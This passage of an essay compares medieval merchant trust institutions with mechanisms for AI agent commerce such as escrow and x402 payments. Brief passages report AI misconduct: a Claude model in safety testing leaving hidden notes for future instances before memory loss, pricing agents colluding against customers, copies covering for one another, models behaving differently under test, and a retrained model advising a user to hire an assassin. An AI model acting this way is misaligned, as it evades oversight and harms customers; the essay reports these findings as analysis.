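
Abun ben Sadaqa, the trader who signed with his birthplace, lived in Jerusalem. Other traders accused him of embezzling from one of them. He wrote to a former associate, Hayyim, that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters, and he later complained that nobody would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, writes that he cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network.

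Hayyim had not cheated anyone, but being seen with Abun's letters embarrassed him. This gave him another reason to avoid Abun, besides the extra cost of keeping a known cheat honest. Shame can therefore help keep merchants from dealing with a cheat even when he offers good terms.

Shame is a cost of cheating that a person feels even if no business is lost. Fear of exclusion is an expectation of losing income. Merchants usually felt both, but the two come apart on a trader's last trade, when exclusion no longer threatens anything and shame still hurts. If *s* is the amount of money that would just compensate a trader for the shame, the honesty condition becomes

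*g* ≤ *s* + *d* × *D* × (*h* − *w*) / (1 − *D*)

Shame therefore serves as a bond and has to be worth as much as the bond it replaces. For people who feel ashamed only when others find out, *s* counts only with probability *d*.

Xu thinks that nobody can shame an agent. Whether an AI system could feel anything like shame is a difficult question, but the honesty condition does not depend on the answer. Anything that makes an agent avoid fraud when it would lose no business has the same effect as *s*. Xu also writes that machines have no motives of their own and that somebody has to specify their goals. If that is right, whoever specifies an agent's goals can include honesty among them.

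Wu and Silva (*Gossip Agents*, 2026) built something close to shame, although they do not call it that. They trained 15 simple programs by trial and error, without language models, in a game played in groups of five. Each program chose whether to cooperate with its whole group or exploit it. The groups formed at random, so a program with a bad reputation still had partners.

Each program received its winnings plus a reward equal to its reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1. Exploiting the group raised a program's winnings by 1 per round, but falling from the best reputation to the worst lowered its reward by 2 per round. Programs with this reward cooperated in about 95% of rounds, while programs without reputations learned to cheat all the time. This shows that a designer can penalize a bad reputation directly, at least when all gossip is true, as it was here.

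### Honesty by training

Developers of language models attempt something similar when they train a model to tell the truth and refuse to take part in fraud. If this training works, it needs no records, fixed names or future trade, and it protects a buyer even on the seller's last sale. But it differs from a merchant's sense of shame in several ways.

Each merchant had his own conscience, while all copies of a model leave training with the same dispositions. Cross and colleagues observed such uniformity in another simulation with GPT-4o. Each agent watched somebody keep $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that person. When the agents had no individual characters to play, all of them paid. When the prompts gave them different backgrounds and personalities, 64.8% paid if others would learn of their choice, and 48.9% paid if nobody would.

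Uniformity makes testing easier, because a test of one copy reveals something about all the others. For the same reason, a trick that gets one copy to cheat will probably work on the rest. Merchants differed from one another, so a swindler who found one corruptible merchant still had to find the next.

A bigger weakness is that a principal can alter an agent's behaviour through its instructions, just as changing the prompts changed these results. Cross and colleagues take the 48.9% as a sign of an inner motive to punish unfairness, but these agents were playing human characters, and the same model might act differently under a seller's instructions.

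The ALIGN games with a known last round are a rough test of whether agents stay honest when dishonesty goes unpunished. In such a game, a self-interested agent should never give anything, because nobody can punish it after the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. The reasoning models gave something in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 96% for GPT-4o Mini and 54% for LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues call such giving irrational over-cooperation, but it would be welcome in a trading partner, much like a conscience.

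*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) suggested that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Zhu and colleagues contrast their own findings with this. In ALIGN, reasoning models that gave nothing without gossip gave in 69% to 100% of rounds when gossip made giving worthwhile. They seem to follow incentives more closely than some chat models do. If so, better reasoning should make agents more responsive to exclusion, but less likely to be honest when no one can exclude them.

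The prompts told every agent that it was self-interested and that only its own payoff counted, so these results do not settle what the models would do without such instructions. Still, a principal who wanted to cheat would probably give an agent similar instructions. Refusing to make a gift is also less serious than taking a customer's money and sending nothing, so a model that refused to give might not cheat a customer. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

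A principal can also do more than give an agent instructions. Anyone who can download a model can retrain it until it no longer refuses to commit fraud. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer controls the training, but the principal can still keep the agent ignorant of the fraud. An honest agent given false data by its principal will sell it in good faith.

Finally, a trading partner cannot see any of this. A Maghribi mentor who had watched an apprentice for ten years knew something about his character. A buyer of data from an unknown agent sees a key and perhaps a claim about which model the agent runs on. The model's developer may have published reassuring test results, but models can behave differently in tests. The buyer also does not know whether the seller uses that model or what instructions it has.

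If buyers cannot recognise an honest model, they will not pay more for its services. Its principal gives up *g* at every opportunity to cheat and gets nothing in return, so sellers with less scrupulous models earn more. Training protects buyers mainly because most principals use a model without modifying it and do not plan to defraud anyone. Training can stop an agent from cheating to reach a goal such as "make $1 million" when its principal never wanted a fraud. The threat of lost business may not prevent such cheating, because a principal who does not know what the agent is about to do cannot weigh the loss and stop the agent.

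## Collective punishment and kinship

Exclusion and shame can deter a trader from cheating, but they don't help a creditor whose debtor has spent the money and retired. Many medieval towns let such a creditor collect from the debtor's fellow townsmen instead.

In *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, Greif calls this practice the community responsibility system. In the 12th and 13th centuries, it let merchants lend to strangers from other towns without knowing a borrower's past or expecting to meet him again. The towns were self-governing communes with their own courts.

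### Why a town paid its merchants' debts

Suppose a Florentine lends money to a merchant from Pisa, who goes home without repaying it. The lender can then recover the money in four steps:

1. He proves the debt to the court in Florence, for example with the written contract, which a borrower would normally take back on paying.
2. Florence asks the court in Pisa for compensation.
3. If Pisa's court accepts the claim, it pays Florence and collects the money from the debtor.
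4. If Pisa's court refuses, Florence seizes goods from any Pisan merchant in the city, even one who has never met the debtor.

These courts served the local elite, but Greif's model shows why they would still rule for a foreigner. Say the debtor owes 110, a loan of 100 plus interest of 10. Complaining costs the lender 1, and each court spends 2 on checking the claim. Florence demands 113 to cover the lender's 111 and its own court's 2. Pisa fines the debtor 115 to cover its own court's 2 as well, so defaulting leaves him 5 worse off than repaying.

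In the earlier example, a trader's future business was worth 19, so he would give it up to keep 110. But if Pisa has 40 such merchants, refusing to pay puts 760 of future trade at risk, as well as any goods they have in Florence. The court therefore pays the debt and punishes the debtor, even if he has made his last journey, because his younger neighbours still want to trade.

Florence needs a reason to be honest too. If the goods it has seized are worth more than its future trade with Pisa, it will keep them even after Pisa pays, and Pisans who foresee this will stay away.

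The two courts could also disagree in good faith. In 1238, a woman named Beatrice asked Florence to retaliate against Pisa over money she said a man's heirs owed her. Florence agreed after Pisa denied the claim. Such retaliation stopped trade for a limited time, and Greif argues that these interruptions were unavoidable. Florence could have invented claims if Pisa had paid even when it thought a claim was false, and Pisa could have denied everything if Florence had never retaliated after a denial.

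Of the 44 Florentine commercial treaties that survive from before 1300, 33 regulate the system. It also comes up in 59 of the 139 surviving letters on economic matters that the mayor of London wrote between 1324 and 1333. These documents show that towns used the threat, but they don't show how many defaults it prevented.

The closest thing to a test comes from the Champagne fairs in France. The king put royal officials in charge of justice there, then restored the old system in 1326 because he thought the change had reduced trade. *The Economic History of Sovereignty* (Boerner and Ritschl, 2008) blames the fairs' decline partly on extortion by the Crown, so the change of courts was probably not the only cause.

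### What the threat depended on

Outsiders had to know which town a merchant belonged to. Nobody carried reliable identity papers, so merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together and witnessed each other's contracts. At the Champagne fairs, many towns had their own scribe, and a contract in his handwriting showed that the debtor belonged to that town.

The town also needed power over its members. In Leeds and two other English towns, a merchant whose default caused a neighbour to lose his goods had to compensate him or face confiscation and expulsion. Some towns paid the foreign creditor themselves and then claimed double the amount from the debtor.

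At first, creditors needed the goods of visiting merchants within reach so that these could be seized. As trade grew, the threat of losing it became enough, and Florence increasingly gave foreign merchants time to leave before it seized anything.

Finally, leaving the group had to be difficult, so that a merchant who had damaged his town's reputation could not easily join another town. A newcomer to Venice paid taxes for at least ten years before becoming a citizen, and in Genoa citizenship took three years.

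Towns applied the system only where a court could check whether somebody had met an obligation. Greif finds that they used it for debts but not for disputes with representatives, who had wide discretion over how to sell a merchant's goods. A group of AI agents could likewise guarantee the delivery of a file more easily than the quality of advice.

### How false membership weakened the system

Greif argues that the system helped trade and towns grow, and that this growth then undermined it. Everyone in a small town knew who belonged, but people who lived just outside a large one could pose as citizens, cheat a foreign merchant and leave the court's jurisdiction.

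Real members also had a reason to disown a debtor. At the fair of St Ives in 1275, creditors tried to make merchants from Leicester pay the debt of Thomas Coventry. The merchants swore that he had never belonged to their town. Coventry then appeared, confirmed that he came from Leicester and sued the creditors for false accusation. The creditors replied that they were Londoners and that the court had no power over them.

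Creditors looked for alternatives. English merchants could pay to register a debt in the royal records, which brought it under the common law. The surviving rolls contain one such entry for 1257 and 43 for 1271.

These impostors used a town's good reputation, which is different from whitewashing, where a trader escapes its own bad record. Digital signatures largely prevent such impersonation. If a group signs each member's key, an outsider cannot fake membership, and the group cannot later deny that it admitted the member.

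But signatures do not stop a cheat from founding a new group, and a group's guarantee is worth no more than what the group itself can lose. A medieval swindler could not found a new city like Pisa to vouch for him, but a principal can create a thousand agents in an afternoon, have them sign for one another and then abandon them all.

Rich merchants also turned against the system, because they could borrow on their own reputations and had the most goods abroad for foreign courts to seize. London's merchants obtained an exemption as early as the 1130s. In 1279, Florence, Venice, Genoa and most cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to end the practice.

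England abolished collective punishment for debts in 1275 and gradually replaced it with royal enforcement against individual debtors. According to a statute of 1283, merchants had since become poorer because they had no quick way to recover their money.

Growth cannot be the whole explanation, however. Boerner and Ritschl find that the basic arrangement lasted in much of Europe until the 17th and even the 18th century. It survived longest where power was still split among many small territories, so towns seem to have kept a flawed system when no larger state offered a better one.

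### Families, partners and guarantors

A merchant could not change who his relatives were, whereas he could leave his town if he accepted the losses. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023), a law article on the economics of collective punishment, summarises Posner's explanation of why early societies made relatives pay for each other's wrongs. People lived too close together to keep secrets, so relatives usually knew who was guilty. The threat of having to pay gave them a reason to turn him in or to restrain him beforehand. Making relatives liable also allowed a larger fine than the culprit could afford.

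Medieval creditors made wide use of family ties. According to Boerner and Ritschl, a father could be liable for his son's business even if it had nothing to do with his own, and a town could imprison the relatives and employees of a debtor who had fled. Relatives in effect insured the merchant, but they charged no premium and often did not supervise him. Boerner and Ritschl argue that merchants therefore took too many risks, though they base this on economic theory rather than a count of failed ventures.

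Firms gradually replaced the family as the group that guaranteed a merchant's obligations. The first partners were mostly brothers, sons and sons-in-law, and outsiders joined later. Any partner could be liable for the firm's whole debt, so partners watched each other closely. Contracts often ran for six to twelve years, and partners could not easily withdraw their capital early.

Joint liability, under which members of a group must repay the debts of any member who defaults, also works for people with little capital. Grameen Bank lends this way to villagers whose reliability it cannot judge. The villagers form small groups and choose their own partners, so they can use what they know about each other to keep out people they do not trust.

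Whether members choose the arrangement seems to matter. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) tested penalties that participants had not chosen. Groups of three played 15 rounds, and in each round everyone received 20 tokens and could put some into a common fund. A third of the time, a computer checked whether anyone had contributed fewer than 11 tokens and, depending on the version of the experiment, fined either that person or the whole group.

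Collective fines were ineffective overall. When members could also punish each other, they contributed less under collective fines than under individual ones, and most participants called collective fines unfair. But the computer could identify the low contributor at no cost, so the experiment left out the main reason for collective liability, which is that insiders know things outsiders cannot find out.

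*Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* describes an experiment in which people committed themselves to the punishment. They cooperated more under collective punishment than under individual punishment or none. The effect required both the commitment and the collective punishment.

### Who could answer for an agent

Four groups might take the place of the town:

| Group | Can outsiders verify membership? | Can it discipline members? | Are assets within reach? | Is leaving costly? |
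|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies of one model | Rarely | Only through the developer | None in common | No, a principal can switch models |
| All agents of one developer | If the developer signs for them | Yes, if they run on its computers | Yes, the developer's | Not for its customers |
| All agents of one principal | If a registry links them | Yes | Yes, the principal's | Yes, unless it can use another company |
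| A voluntary pool | If the pool signs each member's key | Yes, by fines and expulsion | Yes, a shared bond | Only if the pool delays refunds |

Copies of a model resemble a family because they have a common origin. But a copy working for one company cannot supervise a copy working for another, and the two companies share no money. If buyers boycott all copies, each company can switch to another model.

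Copies might still restrain themselves if they cared about each other. Arbel and colleagues cite the shutdown tests, and Hadfield and Koh mention another case, from Anthropic's safety testing, in which a Claude model that expected to lose its memory tried to leave hidden notes for its future instances. This suggests that a model can act with later instances in mind, but it does not show that a copy would give up a profitable fraud to spare copies working for strangers from a boycott.

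Loyalty between copies could make the problem worse, because a loyal copy may cover up another's fraud instead of reporting it. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If agents can collude against customers, a group of them may not police its own members.

A developer could do much of what Pisa's court did. It knows which customer pays for each account, just as townsmen knew each other. A cheated buyer would send the developer the signed record of the sale. The developer would then compensate the buyer and bill the customer whose agent cheated, closing the account if the customer did not pay. If the developer refused to compensate the buyer, other buyers would stop dealing with agents that run on its models.

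This only works while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once customers download a model, its developer has no more power over them than a town had over citizens who had moved abroad. The developer would also need enough information about each sale to judge the complaint, and some customers would not want to share that information.

Large developers would probably face the same split among their customers that divided Florence. A well-known company whose agents trade under its name gains little from a developer's guarantee, but would suffer from a boycott or pay higher prices to fund the guarantee. An unknown customer would gain much more. Developers may therefore prefer to sell the guarantee to customers who want it.

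A law could instead make developers pay for every default, so buyers would not need to organise a boycott. Hadfield and Koh raise an objection to liability for acts that nobody could foresee or prevent, and it would apply to such a law. The law might also lead developers to refuse small or unknown customers, who need the guarantee most.

A principal and its many agents easily pass most of the tests as a group. The principal controls the agents, owns the assets and cannot leave the group, though registration must reveal which agents belong to it. But holding the principal responsible is still individual responsibility, because nobody outside the business is punished for what one of its agents did.

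In a voluntary pool, principals would guarantee each other's agents with a shared bond. Suppose 20 principals each post 2, for a fund of 40. If one agent steals 10, the pool pays the victim. The deposit from that agent's principal covers 2, and the other 19 members lose about 0.42 each. Buyers get the protection of a large bond without any member tying up much money.

The pool protects the buyer but does not necessarily deter the cheat. With *w* at 0.8, as in the earlier example, the cheat gains 10 and loses 3.8 in future business plus its deposit of 2, which leaves it 4.2 ahead. To deter cheating, the pool has to recover at least that much from the cheat, for example by holding back part of every member's earnings or by admitting only principals it can sue.

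Members of larger pools have less incentive to monitor each other. With 200 members, a fraud costs each innocent member only 0.04, so hardly anyone would spend time checking on the others. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* cites a model by Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci in which members of a tribe do less to prevent crime as the tribe grows. A large pool would need to pay someone to monitor its members.

Pools should also avoid members whose agents all run on the same model, because one flaw could make every agent cheat on the same day. Unrelated frauds would rarely happen together, but four frauds of 10 would exhaust the fund. A dishonest principal might also fill all 20 places with its own agents, post 40 and steal 200. Buyers can limit this danger by treating the whole pool as one trader and never having more than 40 at risk with it.

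The merchants' firms suggest further rules. Members could join for a fixed term, leave their money in the pool until the last claims against them have expired, and pay premiums that reflect how risky their agents are. Otherwise, careless members would gain the most from joining, and a member could withdraw its deposit just before its fraud came to light.

### When a boycott is really a prediction

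Florence seized a Pisan's goods to make his town pay, whether or not it believed he was dishonest. A buyer who refuses every copy of an AI model after one copy cheats may have a different reason. Copies share dispositions, so one copy's fraud can be evidence of what the others will do.

Suppose buyers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a defect that makes its copies cheat in 30% of trades. Without the defect, copies cheat in 1% of trades, because some principals order them to. The risk of being cheated in the first trade is then 3.9%. If the copy cheats in that trade, the probability of a defect rises to 77%, and the risk of being cheated by another copy rises to 23%. A buyer can therefore sensibly refuse to deal with the other copies without wishing to punish anyone.

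Once the developer repairs the defect, a buyer who was avoiding a risk will come back, while one who was punishing the group will wait until somebody has compensated the victim. Buyers who avoid a risk also don't need to agree with one another, since each is protecting itself. The developer still has a reason to prevent fraud, because it loses sales until buyers trust the repair.

The inference fails if the fraud had a cause that the other copies do not share, such as the agent's instructions. Hadfield and Koh note that the instructions behind a commercial model are generally hidden from its users. If a principal ordered the fraud and any model would have obeyed, the fraud is not evidence of a defect, and the risk from other copies stays at 3.9%. The same applies if the agent passed on false data from a faulty tool.

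Copies of the same commercial model can also come to behave differently when companies train them further on their own data. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues that Hadfield and Koh cite, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws. The retrained model also advised a user with marital trouble to hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. An agent's misconduct in one area may therefore be a warning about its behavior in other areas, but it is weak evidence about copies that did not receive the same training.

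Dishonest principals may also prefer a particular model, perhaps because it is cheap or refuses fewer requests. Buyers who know only which model they are dealing with then have reason to be wary, even if the model itself is sound. They have much less reason to be wary if they can identify the principal.

Blaming all of a developer's models for what one of them did is even harder to justify. In the purchasing test by Chen and colleagues, two models from the same company differed greatly in how gullible they were, though the test did not measure honesty.

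Buyers also need to know how many honest trades a model's copies make for each fraud. In the example, copies of a sound model would commit about ten frauds in 1,000 trades, so a record of one fraud in 1,000 would be evidence that the model is sound. If buyers blacklisted every model after its first fraud, they would soon lose access to the most popular ones.

### Innocent members, sabotage and scarce suppliers

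Collective punishment punishes innocent people. Towns even held university students liable for their countrymen's debts, and students in Bologna were asking for protection from this by 1155. In a practical defence from 2003, which Chapkovski quotes, the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that a group's members may be best able to identify and control a wrongdoer, and that the threat of a penalty motivates them to do so whether or not they share the blame.

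Liptak's *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?* also quotes Levinson, who doubts that people punished this way are always "truly innocent", since some could have prevented the wrong. George Fletcher, another law professor, objects in the same article that even a group's guilt would not justify punishing everyone in it.

Levinson's argument applies to a developer that can close accounts and to a pool that chooses its members, but not to unrelated companies that use the same model, because they cannot monitor each other. Pool members also have a good answer to Fletcher, because they agreed to the risk in advance and can limit how much they might lose.

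Whoever imposes the penalty may also stop looking for the culprit. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* gives the example of 200 protesters, one of whom causes $500 of damage. Fining each of them $500 deters the offender as much as catching him and fining only him, and it requires no investigation. But it takes $100,000 from the group, nearly all of it from innocent people. An authority that considers only deterrence will ignore that cost. Where records show which agent cheated, the group should pay only the part of the penalty that the culprit can't pay.

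Punishing innocent traders can also make them less honest. In the earlier example, with *w* at zero, future business worth 19 outweighed a gain of 10 from fraud. Suppose each trade now brings a 5% risk that another copy's fraud will permanently shut out every copy. An honest trader's future business is then worth only about 9.3, so cheating becomes the better choice. Group penalties therefore have to be rare or limited, or the group's members must be able to prevent the frauds that trigger them.

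A rival could exploit collective punishment by cheating on purpose. Anybody can rent a copy of a competitor's model and tell it to defraud someone, and might even make a profit, whereas hardly anyone could become a Venetian to ruin Venice's credit. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* reports Dillbary's earlier finding that collective liability can encourage people who know the culprit to lie, and can even encourage harmful acts.

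The best protection is to hold a group responsible only for members it chose to admit and can remove. That rules out penalties on all copies of a model. A pool can ask newcomers for a larger deposit and limit what their agents may sell at first, so that sabotage costs the saboteur more. The group should also have a chance to investigate and pay, as Pisa's court did, before anyone retaliates. Buyers need similar restraints, because a false complaint can also harm a competitor's group.

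A boycott may also hurt the buyers too much to be a believable threat. If only a few developers offer capable models, refusing one of them could leave buyers with worse or more expensive service. The developer knows this and may expect them to give in. More competition makes the threat easier to carry out but also less frightening, because in Greif's model each town cares less about losing one trading partner when it has many others.

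Buyers who refuse a model because they expect it to cheat them do not have this problem, since refusing protects them whatever the developer does. A penalty smaller than a boycott would be a more credible punishment. Italian towns sometimes replaced seizures with a toll on the other town's goods, which compensated creditors while trade went on. A marketplace could add a surcharge to sales by a pool's agents until the pool had paid its victims. The marketplace would have to collect it from everyone, because individual sellers or buyers would gain by agreeing to waive it.

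## Payment through a trusted intermediary

Merchants could keep money out of a cheat's hands by paying through someone both sides trusted, whereas collective punishment repays a victim after a fraud. A seller who had never heard of the buyer might still accept a well-known bank's promise to pay. This works even if the buyer and seller never trade again.

### Two sales on paper

A bill of exchange is a written order to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date. Suppose an 18th-century clothier in Leeds sells £100 of cloth to a London wholesaler who wants three months to pay. The clothier writes a bill ordering the wholesaler to pay £100 in three months, and the wholesaler accepts the bill by signing it.

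The clothier needs wool now, so he signs the back of the bill and gives it to a wool dealer as payment. His signature, called an endorsement, makes him liable if the wholesaler does not pay. The wool dealer endorses the bill too and sells it to a bank for slightly less than £100. After three months, the bank asks the wholesaler for the money. If he can't pay, the bank can demand it from the wool dealer or the clothier. If the dealer has to pay, he can recover the money from the clothier.

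The bank only has to trust one of the three, usually the wool dealer, who is its own customer. It may know nothing about the wholesaler or the clothier. Each endorsement adds another person who must pay if the others fail, so a bill can become safer as it passes from hand to hand. The clothier has less protection, because he bears the loss if the wholesaler goes bankrupt. He would be safer if a London merchant bank accepted the bill in the wholesaler's place, which some banks did for a commission.

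A letter of credit gives the seller a bank's promise to pay from the start. Suppose a roaster in Hamburg orders $50,000 of coffee from an exporter in Brazil.

1. The roaster's bank issues a letter promising to pay the exporter $50,000 in return for certain documents.
2. The exporter ships the coffee and receives a bill of lading, which is the shipping company's receipt and entitles its holder to collect the cargo.
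3. The exporter presents the bill of lading, an invoice and an insurance certificate, and the bank compares them with the letter.
4. If the documents match, the bank pays, even if the roaster has gone bankrupt in the meantime.
5. The roaster repays the bank, receives the documents and collects the coffee.

The exporter relies on the bank for payment, and the roaster knows that the bank will not pay before the coffee is on a ship. The bank knows the roaster and relies on him to pay it back, and it can sell the coffee if he does not.

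However, the bank checks only the documents, not the coffee itself. In a New York case from 1941, a buyer who had ordered bristles alleged that the seller had shipped cow hair and rubbish. The court let the buyer try to stop the payment because the bank had heard about the alleged fraud before paying. An ordinary complaint about quality would not have been enough. A buyer can also require an inspector's certificate, but then has to trust the inspector.

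### What the arrangement requires

An intermediary can replace trust in a stranger under three conditions:

- The seller can rely on the intermediary for payment and need not trust the buyer.
- The intermediary has a lasting identity and assets.
- Somebody can check the condition for releasing the money.

A seller can safely serve even a thousand buying agents started by one principal, each under a new key, as long as a trustworthy intermediary holds the money for each order in escrow. A selling agent that disappears without delivering is not paid, so escrow deters cheating even by agents with no future business to lose.

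Copying the traders does not affect the intermediary's identity or assets either, but the intermediary needs its own reason to be honest. Suppose an escrow service charges 1% and holds each payment for a week. At any time, it holds as much money as it earns in fees over 100 weeks. If it could take that money and lose only its future fees, it would have a financial reason to stay honest only if it expected almost two more years of business. A bank also has capital and a licence to lose, and owners whom a court can find. An escrow service set up yesterday under a new key may have none of these, so agents need a reliable way to tell a real intermediary from an impostor.

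The condition for releasing payment is the hardest part to apply to AI agents. The coffee exporter had to produce a receipt from a shipping company with no stake in the sale, but an agent that sells a research report can produce only the report itself.

### Why two strangers cannot swap fairly on their own

In a fair exchange, either both parties receive what they were promised or neither receives anything. In 1999, Pagnia and Gärtner showed that two parties who distrust each other cannot guarantee this without a third party. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls the result a "foundational truth". *Fair Exchange*, a later survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, credits Even and Yacobi with a formal proof in 1980.

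Suppose a buyer and a seller exchange a digital payment for a file by sending messages back and forth. One message from the seller completes the file. A seller who distrusts the buyer will send that message only after receiving the payment, but could then keep the payment and never send it. If the seller sends the file first, the buyer can keep it without paying.

This result covers only what messages alone can guarantee, so strangers can still trade without an intermediary if the seller wants to protect its future business. The proof also assumes that each item is indivisible. If the parties can split a purchase into small pieces, one of them still has an unfair advantage at some point, but less is at stake.

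Blockchains let a program act as the third party. If both items are tokens on the same ledger, the program can swap them in a single step. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) explains that traders then no longer have to trust any single entity. They still have to trust the program's code, and *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) points out that they also have to trust that a majority of the computers maintaining the ledger are honest. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that fair exchange requires an identified participant whom everyone trusts in advance, so a blockchain changes whom traders trust but they still need to trust someone.

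A program on a ledger also can't check whether a report is good. According to *Formalizing Cost Fairness for Two-Party Exchange Protocols using Game Theory* (2022), such programs usually pay or refund when someone submits a proof that the transfer succeeded or that one side misbehaved. Proof is easy for a well-known software package, because anyone can compare the file's digital fingerprint with a published one. But the buyer has to know in advance exactly which file it wants, and agents often buy answers that don't exist yet.

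A seller can cheat when the intermediary checks goods against a loose description. Pagnia and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a text on some subject and gives the intermediary a program that looks for certain keywords. A seller who has seen the program can string the keywords together into a worthless text and collect the payment. An AI model that grades reports against a published list of criteria could have the same weakness.

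Pagnia and colleagues also note that one intermediary can handle the exchange while another checks the items. This division suits agents because judging work is harder to automate than holding money.

### Who holds the money now

| System | Who holds the money? | What releases it? | Who loses if the goods are worthless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit | The bank promises its own money | Documents that match the letter | The buyer, unless the seller repays |
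| Card payment | The customer's bank reserves the amount, then the shop receives it | The shop's request, which a later dispute can reverse | Usually the shop, if the customer wins the dispute |
| Basic x402 payment | Nobody | The buyer's signature, after a check by a payment relay | The buyer |
| ERC-8183 job | A program | An evaluator's approval | The buyer if the evaluator approves, the seller if not |

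When a customer pays by card, the shop receives the money without waiting for the customer to inspect the goods. If the goods never arrive, the customer can ask for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the shop. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the bank that processes its card payments usually bears the loss, so it screens shops.

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" form of fair exchange, in which the third party steps in only if someone cheats or a computer crashes. Chargebacks follow the same principle, which keeps costs down because most sales go smoothly. Pagnia and colleagues advise traders to start by sending whichever item an intermediary can take back. An intermediary can reverse a card payment, but nobody can reliably take back a file, since the buyer may have copied it. A dishonest buyer of data can therefore keep the data and recover the money.

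When an agent pays by card, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the customer's consent in signed documents called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate records what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Either can serve as evidence in a dispute. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported AP2's launch, including Mastercard, American Express and Coinbase.

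The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check an agent's signature, and Mastercard's Agent Pay ties a card credential to a particular agent.

Such records help a customer whose agent overspends. But if the agent orders a suitable pair of running shoes and the box arrives empty, the mandate only proves what the shop agreed to send. Like the documents presented under a letter of credit, a mandate describes goods that its issuer has not inspected. Payment networks still decide who is liable, and AP2 aims to supply evidence for that decision.

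### What an x402 relay does and does not do

x402, the protocol for paying for single web requests, uses a relay called a facilitator as the intermediary. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The seller's server states a price, and the buyer's agent replies with a signed payment. The facilitator then checks the payment, the server prepares the answer, the facilitator transfers the money, and the server sends the answer.

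The facilitator protects the seller from a worthless payment but does not protect the buyer from a seller who sends nothing. No bank has promised to pay, and once the transfer settles, no chargeback can reverse it. A seller can also go unpaid if its server sends the answer after the check but before the transfer, because the transfer may fail.

Even in this limited role, facilitators have been unreliable. Wang and colleagues tested 15 of them, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules, and each broke at least one. The tests uncovered 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some that let buyers avoid paying and others that let attackers steal from facilitators. The companies acknowledged the problems, and some, including Coinbase, made changes. Wang and colleagues could not tell how often anyone had exploited the flaws, but a single flaw in a shared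 facilitator can expose thousands of sellers.

Sellers can now also offer refundable payments, though someone still has to decide when a buyer deserves a refund. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed a version of x402 that separates reserving the money from collecting it, as card payments do, and the project adopted it in May.

An option in the specification may also attract few users. Ling and colleagues looked at an older option that lets the final price depend on how much of a service the buyer uses. By June 2026, only 259 listings offered it, and 185 of those came from one address that had never settled a payment.

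### How job escrow works

The draft standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) covers larger jobs on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It defines three roles: a client that pays for the job, a provider that does the work, and an evaluator that decides whether the provider has done it.

The client creates a job, names the evaluator and sets a deadline. Once the client and provider agree on a price, the client pays it into the escrow program and can no longer withdraw it at will. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work, such as its digital fingerprint. The program pays the provider if the evaluator approves the work and refunds the client if the evaluator rejects it.

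The evaluator can be a company, another program or the client itself. The escrow program never examines the work, and no one can appeal the evaluator's decision.

If the evaluator does not decide by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, even if the provider has already submitted the work. A client that is also the evaluator can therefore read a good report, do nothing and get its money back. An independent evaluator protects the provider from this, but only if it decides in time.

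The example code that accompanies the standard pays the evaluator a fee only for approving work, which gives the evaluator a reason to approve bad work. A flat fee for either decision would remove this bias.

The written standard also requires clients to state the price they expect when they pay, so that a provider cannot raise it at the last moment. The example code leaves out this check, so a provider who saw the payment coming could raise the price to the full amount the client had allowed the program to withdraw.

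### A $200 research job

Suppose an agent wants to hire an unknown agent to write a $200 report on battery suppliers. Marc's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce* describes an escrow service that charges 1% on completion, which is $2 here. Assume that an independent evaluator charges $5 whether it approves or rejects the report, and that it recognises 80% of worthless reports.

If the client pays in advance without escrow, it loses $200 whenever the provider cheats. The evaluator recovers an average of $160 of that loss and costs about $7 per job. Escrow is therefore worth its cost if more than about 4% of unknown providers would cheat. A client that has only an open registry to rely on can hardly rule out a rate that high.

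Escrow at this level of accuracy does not stop cheating on a large scale. An agent that writes worthless reports at almost no cost could send them to 1,000 clients under 1,000 names. The evaluators would approve about 200, and the agent would collect $40,000. A bond of more than $50 per report, forfeited on rejection, would make this unprofitable.

The provider might also bribe the evaluator. If the evaluator earns $5 per job and the discount factor is 0.95, as in the earlier example, its future business is worth $95. A provider could offer it $100 to approve a worthless report, and both would gain. An evaluator who expects about 1,000 more jobs has close to $5,000 to lose, so clients should prefer evaluators with plenty of other work.

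One proposal in the online discussion of *ERC-8183* would assign evaluators partly at random from those who had posted a stake, so that a client could not pick a friendly one.

Another participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion asked why the client cannot release the money itself when there is no dispute. The standard allows this only if the client is also the evaluator. If satisfied clients could always release the money and the evaluator judged only the remaining jobs, escrow would work more like the optimistic exchange of Asokan and colleagues. If one job in ten went to the evaluator, the average cost of evaluation per job would fall from $5 to $0.50.

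The client could also divide the report into four parts and pay $50 for each. A provider who stopped after the first payment would get only a quarter of the price. Dividing the payment is less useful if the early parts are easy and the value is in the conclusion.

### A $0.002 data request

Suppose the agent needs a current exchange rate every ten seconds, at $0.002 per request. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives a standard American card fee of 2.9% plus $0.30. The fixed $0.30 alone is 150 times the price of a request.

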